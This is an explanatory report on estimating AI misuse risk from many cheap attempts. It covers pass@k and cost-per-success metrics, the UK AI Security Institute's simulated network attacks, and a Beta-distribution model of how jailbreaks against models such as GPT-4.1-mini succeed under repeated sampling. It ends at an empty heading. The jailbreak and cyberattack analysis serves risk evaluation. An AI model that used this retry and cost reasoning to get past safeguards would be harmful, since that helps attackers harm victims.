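# Estimating AI misuse risk when many people each make many cheap attempts

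## The quantities that make up aggregate misuse risk

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that built it. Aggregate misuse risk is the total expected harm from everyone's attempts at misuse over a given period, usually a year. Estimating it requires facts about the model, but also estimates of how many people would try, how often they would try, and how much harm a successful attempt would cause.

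Developers mostly study the model, mainly with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, a seriously harmful task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses them. Testers score the model on tasks that stand in for a route to serious harm. A low score supports the argument that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no special protection. If the score is high, the model needs safeguards that stop or discourage harmful use: training it to refuse, running classifiers (programs that score text for signs of harm), and limiting access to vetted users.

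The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno notes that results vary substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers. Shah and colleagues raise a similar concern about testing safeguards, since a bad actor may try much harder than the testers did. They propose giving the testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

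Even a thorough test is small compared with deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model helps with some harmful task once in a thousand tries, a test of 100 runs will show no successes about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and the model will look safe.

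The number to multiply by one in a thousand is the number of harmful attempts, not the number of users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 news brief citing Bloomberg. Nearly all of them have no interest in hurting anyone, so the number of harmful attempts is far smaller, and it is also much harder to find out.

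### Four factors and their units

The basic identity is:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success per attempt × harm per success

An actor is a person or group that tries to use a model to cause harm. The probability has no unit, and harm can be measured in dollars, deaths or anything else countable, so the product is in units such as dollars or deaths per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from older safety-critical industries, where analysts multiply how often a chain of events starts by the chance that it completes and by the damage if it does. It splits the frequency into the number of actors and the attempts per actor. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists the same four dimensions in its account of the field's foundations. Some versions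 merge the first two. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a single yearly number of attacks for each route to harm, then adds up the risk from all routes.

A worked case comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the organisation SaferAI. One of its nine scenarios concerns ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies. These are the central estimates for a world in which AI gives the gangs no real help:

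| Quantity | Unit | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Gangs of about ten people | 10 |
| Attempts per actor | Attacks per gang per year | 200 |
| Probability of success | Share of attacks that succeed | 6.4% |
| Harm per success | US dollars | About $0.8 million |

That makes 2,000 attacks, 128 successes and roughly $100 million of damage a year.

The inputs are much less certain than the multiplication makes them appear. Murray and colleagues put the number of gangs between 1 and 40. For attacks per gang, they tried three methods, which produced 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. Two of those three figures came from dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate, because almost nobody records failed attacks. This difficulty applies to the identity in general. Attempts mostly leave no trace unless they succeed, so the number of attempts and the success rate are often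 two guesses constrained only by their product.

The units are also easy to misread. "Actor" here means a gang of ten, so anyone who multiplies the number of gangs by the number of attacks per person will be off by a factor of ten. "Success" means that the gang stole and encrypted the victim's data, whether or not the victim then paid. Only about 30% pay, so the harm figure adds $650,000 of recovery costs to an average ransom of $165,000 that counts non-payers as zero. Defining success as getting paid would cut the probability to about 1.9% and leave out the recovery costs of every victim who refused. Either definition can work if the probability and the harm figure both use it.

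Multiplying the number of actors by their average number of attempts and average success rate can give the wrong expected number of successes. If nine unskilled actors each make 1,000 attempts with no chance of success, and one expert makes 10 attempts with a 10% chance each, the expected number of successes is one. But the average actor makes 901 attempts and the average success rate across actors is 1%, so multiplying these by ten actors gives about 90. The identity holds only if the success rate is averaged over attempts, which gives more weight to actors who make more attempts. If more skilled actors also make more attempts, averaging across actors gives too low a number. It is safer to split actors into groups with similar skill and persistence and add up the groups' expected successes.

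The product includes harm that would have happened without the model. Uplift is the increase in harm that the model causes, which Anterola and colleagues calculate by working out the product with and without AI and subtracting. A model can raise any of the factors, and the gains multiply. If the gangs above had made 300 attacks each instead of 200, and 9.6% had succeeded instead of 6.4%, each factor would have risen by half and the yearly damage would have more than doubled.

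### Three meanings of "attempt"

The word "attempt" causes more trouble than any of the numbers, because people use it for events of very different sizes.

The smallest unit is one model output, a single reply to a request. Jones and colleagues use this unit in their elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour in a single sampled output. A larger unit is one agent run, in which a model with access to tools works towards a goal through many steps and may produce hundreds of outputs. Cyber evaluations often report rates per agent run. The largest unit is one real-world attack or plot, which may involve many agent runs or none, along with money, materials, accomplices and a victim who may fight back.

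A rate measured at one of these levels is weak evidence about the rate at another unless the steps in between are also estimated. Musheno describes two findings from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The models in that trial date from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, the rates of writing a feasible protocol and of completing the laboratory work are separate quantities, and only the second belongs in a sum of real-world attacks. For their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues use agents' results on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as a proxy for capability, and say that these are not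 a direct estimate of how often real cybercrime succeeds.

Ignoring the levels can greatly inflate an estimate of harm. While looking for data on attack frequency for the SaferAI report, Murray and colleagues found a published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Spread over the roughly 3,000 people they assumed to be carrying out such attacks, that is about 160,000 attempts per person per year, or some 500 a day. They concluded that such statistics may well count every phishing email or network scan as an attack. Multiplying the 493 million by the 6.4% success rate and the $0.8 million of harm from the table gives about $25 trillion a year, fifty times the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime worldwide. Both inputs might be correct in their own terms, but the 6.4% applies to a gang that has picked a vulnerable company and launched an attack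 on it, while the 493 million is something closer to a count of initial probes.

The mistake can also make risk look too small. Suppose a model gives harmful help in one output out of a thousand, and 50 groups a year are planning to cause harm. Multiplying the two gives only 0.05. But if each group sends 2,000 requests and the outputs are independent, each has about an 86% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, so most of the 50 would get some help. The per-output rate doesn't measure how many of them would go on to cause harm.

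One solution is to count at a single level and account for the other levels within it. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of potential targets, from an attack, which has one target. In a scenario built on phishing campaigns, they count attacks and assume that the campaign's preparatory steps always succeed, because no attack would begin without them.

### Expected successes and the chance of at least one

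With a consistent unit, two different questions remain. One asks how many successes to expect. The other asks how likely it is that there will be any. For n attempts that each succeed with probability p, the expected number of successes is n × p. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n if they are independent, and the at-least-one probability is:

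1 − (1 − p)^n

Let 500 people make 20 real-world attempts each, which is 10,000 attempts in all.

| Success per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | About 1% |

When the expected number is well below one, the two measures nearly coincide. Above that they part company: the at-least-one probability flattens out just under 100%, while expected successes keep climbing. (Capability benchmarks use the same pair of ideas under the names pass@1 and pass@k, for success on one attempt and within k attempts.)

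Assuming for now that a test run is equivalent to a real-world attempt, a test of 100 runs with no successes barely helps to distinguish the top row, with ten expected successes, from the bottom row, with a 1% chance of one. The test would produce no successes about 90% of the time if p were 0.001, and almost always if p were 0.000001. That result is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely in the safe case as in the dangerous one. Jones and colleagues try to get around this problem by forecasting rare behaviour from patterns in small tests.

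Which measure to use depends on the harm. For fraud, where each success costs a victim some money and the losses add up, the expected number of successes is the natural choice. The probability of at least one success is useless there because it is always close to one. For a catastrophe, that probability is more useful than the expected number because, as Jones and colleagues say of high-stakes risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". They allow each request its own probability of success, so their formula multiplies together the probabilities that each request will not succeed and subtracts the product from one. They call the result "aggregate risk", which is slightly misleading because it is a probability and does not measure the size of the harm.

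The two cases can have the same expected harm. Ten successes that each cause $10 million in harm total $100 million, which is also the expected harm from a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. An insurer with enough capital might treat them alike, but a government probably shouldn't. Murray and colleagues concede that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount, and that experts find it hard to judge rare extreme losses by intuition.

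### What the arithmetic assumes

The table of 10,000 attempts takes several things for granted, and all of them are doubtful.

This calculation gives every attempt the same odds, although actors differ in skill, and targets and requests also vary. It also treats the attempts as independent. That assumption can greatly change the chance of at least one success, but it doesn't affect the expected number of successes. Suppose all 500 people copy the same method, which has a 0.1% chance of working every time for everyone and otherwise never works. The expected number of successes is still 10, because expected values add up whether or not the events are linked, but the chance of at least one success falls from near-certainty to 0.1%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification in their model, which neglects correlation between the stages of an attack.

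Misuse risk also depends on whether the actor has a verifier, meaning some way to tell a successful attempt from a failed one. Without one, a single correct answer among a thousand plausible wrong ones counts as a success in the formula, but the person reading them may be no better off. Someone trying to crash a program can easily check whether it crashed. In other fields, checking one answer may take more work than producing a thousand.

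The figure of 500 people is also an assumption. If attempts take less money or effort, or become more likely to succeed, more people may try, so the number of people can depend on the success rate it is multiplied by.

The example also assumes that nobody reacts to the attacks. Companies ban accounts, victims patch their systems and the police make arrests, any of which could cut the 20 attempts short or make the remaining ones less likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues leave defenders' responses to AI out of their initial models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. That may be right for a year or two in ransomware, but it is a forecast about behaviour, and the $100 million figure does not account for defenders' responses.

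## Success on one attempt, success within k attempts, and cost per success

Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 2 of 100 test runs. The tester can report a 2% success rate, a 19% chance of at least one success in ten runs, or the average cost per success. All three figures come from the same 100 runs, but 2% sounds much more reassuring than 19%, and the cost may be lower than readers would expect from either percentage.

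### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It suits a user who will try once and live with the result. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters to someone who can keep trying and needs a single success. pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, so it measures reliability. A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds cares about pass^k, because one wrong refund in ten is already a problem.

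If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, is p^k. If p is 90%, ten attempts are almost certain to include a success, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%.

Safeguards must also be reliable over many attempts. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

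The pass@k metric comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. They wrote 164 programming problems with automatic tests and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed, where each attempt was one program written by the model. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. If each attempt had had the same 28.8% chance of success on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but some problems were much harder than others. A user would get a working program for 70.2% of the problems only if they could tell which of the 100 programs worked.

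Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary, depends on k. For one of their smaller models, 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because repeating nearly the same program adds little. Testers who tune a model for its best single answer may therefore underestimate what it can do in 100 attempts.

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts and see whether any succeeded. That gives a single yes or no per task, which is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that succeeded, and calculated:

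pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no success. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the formula, partly because a single batch of 200 attempts gives pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100.

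For 2 successes in 100 runs and k = 10, the fraction is the chance that both successes fall among the 90 runs left out of the group. This chance is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.809, so pass@10 is about 19.1%.

Putting the measured 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 18.3%. The difference from the unbiased estimate is small here, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and the bias is always downwards. The curve flattens as p rises, so a measured rate that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it.

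An unbiased estimate is right on average over many tests but can be far off in any one of them. Two successes in 100 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 0.24% to 7%, so the true pass@10 could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The formula also becomes useless as k gets close to n. With k = 100, it gives 100% if even one of the 100 runs succeeded, however lucky that run was. The formula is undefined for k above n, so we can't use a few hundred runs to estimate the chance of success within a million requests without further assumptions.

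### Expected cost per success

pass@k leaves open how many attempts an attacker would make. Often the limit is money, so Irregular, in *When Success Rates Mislead*, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, failures included, divided by the number of successes. Irregular is a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks. It gives two measured cases, in which an attempt is one agent run:

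| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The last column is the cost per run divided by the success rate. The network challenge has more than twice the success rate of the cryptography challenge, yet each success on it costs over four times as much.

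The cost of a successful run understates the cost of getting a success because it leaves out the failed runs. Failed runs also tend to cost more. A successful run stops when it reaches its goal, while a failed run usually continues until it hits the limit, which was 100 iterations for the cryptography challenge and 1,000 for the network. Quoting the $2.87 cost of a successful run as the price of solving the cryptography challenge would understate that price by a factor of 78.

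The distinction also matters when comparing models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a cost per success similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the later model's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at equal token prices. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token.) GPT-6 Astra also solved more of the challenges, so its cost per success was probably lower too, though cheaper successful runs alone wouldn't show that.

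A cheap, unreliable model can cost as little per success as an expensive, reliable one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares the prices of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost $0.28. At those prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro would match Opus 4.5's cost per success on a task that it solved only 2.2% of the time. This assumes that its failed runs would cost no more than its successful ones, which Irregular's figures make doubtful.

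The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker will pay more. If the odds stay at 1.7% on every run, an attacker has an even chance of solving the cryptography challenge within 41 runs, or about $156. To have a 95% chance, the attacker must be ready to pay for 175 runs, or about $670. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of success requires a budget of about three times the expected cost.

The success rate is the larger source of uncertainty. Irregular's post doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce the 4.16% rate. If that was the count, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000, so the $965 figure is far less precise than it looks.

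### When a 1% success rate is enough

Irregular argues that a task with a success rate as low as 1.7% should count as "practically solved" if the cost per success is manageable. If each run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, a success costs $100 on average, which many criminals could afford.

The argument rests on several premises:

- Another attempt is cheap compared with what the actor can spend.
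- A failed attempt leaves the target as open as it was before, or there are other targets just as good.
- The actor can tell when an attempt has worked.
- Failure brings no punishment.

If all of these premises hold, and the chance of success doesn't fall from one attempt to the next, the actor can keep paying for attempts until one succeeds. Irregular defends the premises about targets and punishment at some length. It says less about recognising a success, perhaps because its test challenges check for success automatically.

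The premises best fit wide-net crime, where attackers target many systems and don't much care which ones they get into. As Irregular points out, a failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged, the attacker is hard to identify, and defenders have to find the real threats among a lot of noise. The sums also favour the attacker, since the average ransom of $165,000 in SaferAI's ransomware scenario would pay for about 170 successes at $965 each. Carrying out a whole attack takes much more than solving one test challenge, but it could cost many times $965 and still be profitable.

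Retries may cost more than Irregular's figures suggest, because those figures cover only the cost of running the model. Suppose each run also takes $30 of somebody's time to choose a target and look at the result. The cryptography challenge then costs about $1,990 per success instead of $224, and the network challenge about $1,690 instead of $965, so the cryptography challenge becomes the more expensive of the two. A low success rate multiplies every cost of an attempt, so a small cost that the tester leaves out can add more to the total than the cost of running the model. Attackers who also automate choosing targets and checking results would get closer to Irregular's figures.

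A covert operation against one well-defended target is a different matter, and Irregular makes an exception for it. There a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off the route, or have legal and political consequences. A simple model shows how much this changes. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Every attempt ends in success, in being shut out, or in another try, so with unlimited money the chance of ever succeeding is:

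p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 1% and q at 20%, this comes to just under 5%. A larger budget can't raise it, because the attacker runs out of chances long before running out of money. With p at 90% and the same q, it is 98%. For this kind of attacker, pass@1 is much more informative than the cost per success, and pass^k is the right measure if several steps must all work the first time. However, an attacker with a good enough copy of the target could fail on the copy as often as necessary and attack the real system only once something works. A low success rate in tests would then be less of an obstacle than the formula implies.

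The argument fails for physical experiments because they take time. If an experiment takes three weeks and works 1% of the time, one person repeating it would need 100 tries on average, or almost six years. Someone with time for only five tries has about a 5% chance of success. Running many experiments at once would shorten the wait, but it takes more equipment, materials and people, and makes discovery more likely. It may also be unclear whether an experiment has worked. The price of the model's advice hardly matters here. Irregular's argument that cost is the main barrier is explicitly about cyberattacks, which need "no physical logistics".

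### When no run succeeds

Cost per success has no value when the number of successes is zero, since it would mean dividing by zero. What a tester can do is work out how high the success rate might still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. At 95% confidence, then, no successes in 100 runs rules out only success rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a success. (For very small tests the rule is a little too cautious. With ten runs it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.)

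Suppose a tester spends M dollars on n runs and none succeeds. Each run cost M/n, and by the rule the success rate could be as high as 3/n, so the expected cost per success could be as low as M/3. Because n cancels out, this lower bound depends only on the total the tester spent.

Reports of unsolved tasks should therefore state how much money was spent on the attempts. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the tester abandoned after $2. By the calculation above, a success on the first task would cost at least about $3,300 on average, while a success on the second might cost only 67 cents. Irregular also wants testers to report what they spent on tools or human assistance for the model.

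Its claim that zero successes mark a likely limit of the model's capability is less convincing, because the chance of seeing a success depends on how many runs the tester makes. With a true success rate of 4.16%, a test of 24 runs would show no successes 36% of the time. The same model could therefore seem to have reached its limit in one test and to have "practically solved" the task in another.

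The rule of three applies only to further runs of the same kind and length. A run that the tester cuts off too early counts as a failure, and repeating it a thousand times at the same length may not produce a success. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run. At the higher limit, the average run cost only around $10, and every run cost less than $60.

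Longer runs succeed more often, but they can cost an attacker more per success. In the institute's results, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The cost per success therefore fell at first, because very short runs almost never succeed, and later rose as failing runs used more tokens. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the short runs would take 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million. An attacker on a tight budget might therefore do better with short runs, even though a tester looking for the highest success rate would choose long ones.

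Testing at several limits deals with both problems. Similarly, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares security agents at fixed levels of cost instead of reporting only their best results.

### The UK institute's simulated network attacks

The institute's "cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks that an agent must break into and take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step corporate attack that Anterola and colleagues used as a proxy for criminal capability. It has about 20 machines, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An attempt is one agent run of up to 100 million tokens.

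Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, as the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and, in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported better results. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a harder range. These are the completion counts:

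| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
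| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The early version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, which gives an estimated 71% chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) and a just under 1% chance of success in all three (pass^3). The newer version completed 6 of 10, which raises these estimates to 97% and 17%. Either version would therefore probably succeed at least once for an attacker who could try three times, but would be a poor choice for one who needed three successes in a row.

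Ten runs are too few to say much about the gap between the two versions. If they were equally capable, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the early one never finished, is better evidence that it had improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces some of the public disagreement about the model to confusion between the two versions, since some people were citing tests of the early one. The count for GPT-5.5 also changed between reports. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave it as 2 of 10, from the institute's first announcement.

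A full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute. If Mythos Preview had cost the same per run, each completed attack would have cost about $280 at 3 successes in 10 runs, or about $140 at 6 in 10. Mythos Preview may well have cost more, but even several times these amounts would be small compared with the ransoms discussed above.

For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the institute estimated the cost of a run at $1.19. Ten failed runs would cost about $12, so the M/3 calculation gives a lower bound of about $4 per success. The bound is statistically correct, but a cost that low is not very plausible, because the model made less progress on average than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was itself well behind the leaders. The rule of three does not take into account the number of steps completed, which is additional evidence.

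The early ranges were easy targets, which matters for the argument about retries. The agents started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. Real criminals would find such conditions only at poorly defended organisations.

Zero Energy is a more secure network, and the institute did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so the cost per run equals the cost per success, but the expected cost depends on the mean, which could be higher than the median if a few runs were very long. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't apply directly to what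 a member of the public could do with them. It also made a configuration error that gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than it intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its zero successes may depend on the budget.

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't establish that a model always succeeds. The exact calculation behind the rule of three, applied to failures instead of successes, gives a failure rate of up to about 22% at 95% confidence. But even a 78% success rate would change the analysis of covert operations, because an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding on the first try, even if any failure would alert the defenders and end the operation. Detecting failed attempts would no longer offer much protection, and defenders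 would have to stop an attack while it was under way. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network, so its runs can't show how often a team would stop an attack within the 15 hours of a typical run.

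## Why repeated attempts are not independent coin flips

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies when attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. Test results mostly don't fit these conditions, because the reported p is usually an average over many tasks, some much harder than others.

Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, averaged over a large set of tasks. If every task has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts at each will produce at least one success on 95% of them. If half the tasks have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but no number of attempts will solve more than half the tasks. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the others, so the share of tasks solved stays at 1% however many attempts it makes. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one success.

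| Attempts per task | Every task at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% | One in a hundred at 100%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 1% |

Attempts succeed on the easy tasks first, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are harder than average. Putting the average success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k ignores this, so its estimate of the share of tasks solved within k attempts can be too high but never too low. This is because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over unequal tasks is at least its value at the average p. The lowest possible share is the average rate itself, since more attempts can't undo a success on the first. An average success rate of 1% per attempt is therefore consistent with anywhere from 1% to 95% of tasks being solved within 300 attempts.

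The average rate still gives the right expected number of successes, but many of them may be repeats on the same few easy tasks.

If the tester instead measures a separate rate for each task, applies the formula to each, and averages the results, a small test will err in the opposite direction and underestimate the risk. Suppose every task has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the tester makes 100 attempts at each. About 37% of the tasks will show no success by chance, and the calculation will assign them a rate of zero. The forecast chance of at least one success then can't exceed about 63%, even for a million attempts, when the true figure is practically 100%. A better forecast needs an assumption about how the rates vary across tasks, including those where the tester saw no successes.

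### The Beta model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes such an assumption for jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In this paper, an attempt is one attacking prompt and one model output, which an automated judge marks as harmful or not. They measure the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful goals on which the attacker gets past the safeguards within N attempts.

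The model assumes that each goal has a fixed chance θ of being achieved on any one attempt, and that θ varies across goals according to a Beta distribution. This distribution can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). A small α means that many goals have θ near zero, and a small β means that many have θ near one.

A goal with chance θ resists N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. To get the share of all goals that resist, multiply this by the density and integrate over θ. The new factor (1 − θ)^N merges with the (1 − θ)^(β−1) already in the density, so the result is another Beta integral with β + N in place of β:

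share still resisted = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

B is the integral that normalises the density, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the last ratio approaches N^(−α), which leaves:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The share of goals still resisted therefore falls as a power of N. If α = β = 1, every value of θ is equally likely and the share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so a tenth of the goals are still resisted after nine attempts. The coin-flip formula, using the average success rate of 50%, would give only 0.2%.

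It's easy to see why α alone sets the speed. The goals still standing after N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Near zero, the share of goals with θ below some small value x is proportional to x^α, and setting x to 1/N gives the power law. Halving the share still resisted takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if α is 1, about 6.5 times as many if it is 0.37, and 76 times as many if it is 0.16. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

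The model also implies that after N failed attempts at a goal, the next attempt has an α / (α + β + N) chance of success. For one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values were α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, so the first attempt at a goal has a 15% chance of success, while the next attempt after 100 failures has a 0.36% chance. The chance falls because 100 failures are strong evidence that the goal was hard from the start. An estimated cost per success based on the average rate is therefore far too low for someone who wants one particular goal and has already failed at it many times.

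### How well the model predicts

To test the model, Feng and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench. They combined three automated attacks, two target models and two judges, which made twelve combinations. For each request they made 10,000 attempts, enough to measure ASR@1000 directly. They then pretended to have seen only 100 of those attempts per request, fitted α and β to them, and predicted ASR@1000. Their preferred version starts from the measured ASR@100 and uses the model only for what happens afterwards:

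predicted ASR@1000 = 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1000)^α

The model's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the task-by-task calculation. The paper's introduction gives the model's error as 1.25, but the twelve individual results average 1.66. The task-by-task forecasts were never too high and were as much as 22.6 points too low, as one would expect from a method that treats every goal without an observed success as impossible.

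Using the average rate for every goal would have erred in the other direction, by overestimating how often repeated attempts succeed. If every goal had the 15% chance per attempt in the GPT-4.1-mini example, fewer than one goal in a thousand would have remained unachieved after 50 attempts. In fact, 7.4% remained unachieved after 1,000 attempts.

The Beta curve passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three tended to have more goals on which attempts almost never or almost always succeed than the curve predicts. The fitted values are also specific to a particular combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only the judge lowered the measured ASR@1000 from 97.6% to 88.0%.

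Testers with a limited budget often learn more by testing more goals than by making more attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. At the GPT-4.1-mini values of α and β, any number of attempts at a single goal gives no more information about the average success rate than α + β + 1, or about 3.5, attempts at separate goals.

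Because α differs between attacks, their ranking can change with the number of attempts. An attack called ADV-LLM beat GPT-4.1-mini's safeguards more often on the first attempt than the simpler attack in the example above. By 15 attempts the simpler attack had overtaken it, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM had the higher average success rate in the fitted curves, about 27% against 15%, but it fell behind because its α was only 0.16. For most goals, it either succeeded almost at once or hardly ever succeeded. A tester who picks the attack that works best on single attempts could therefore pick the wrong one for studying persistent attackers.

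### How far the power law extends

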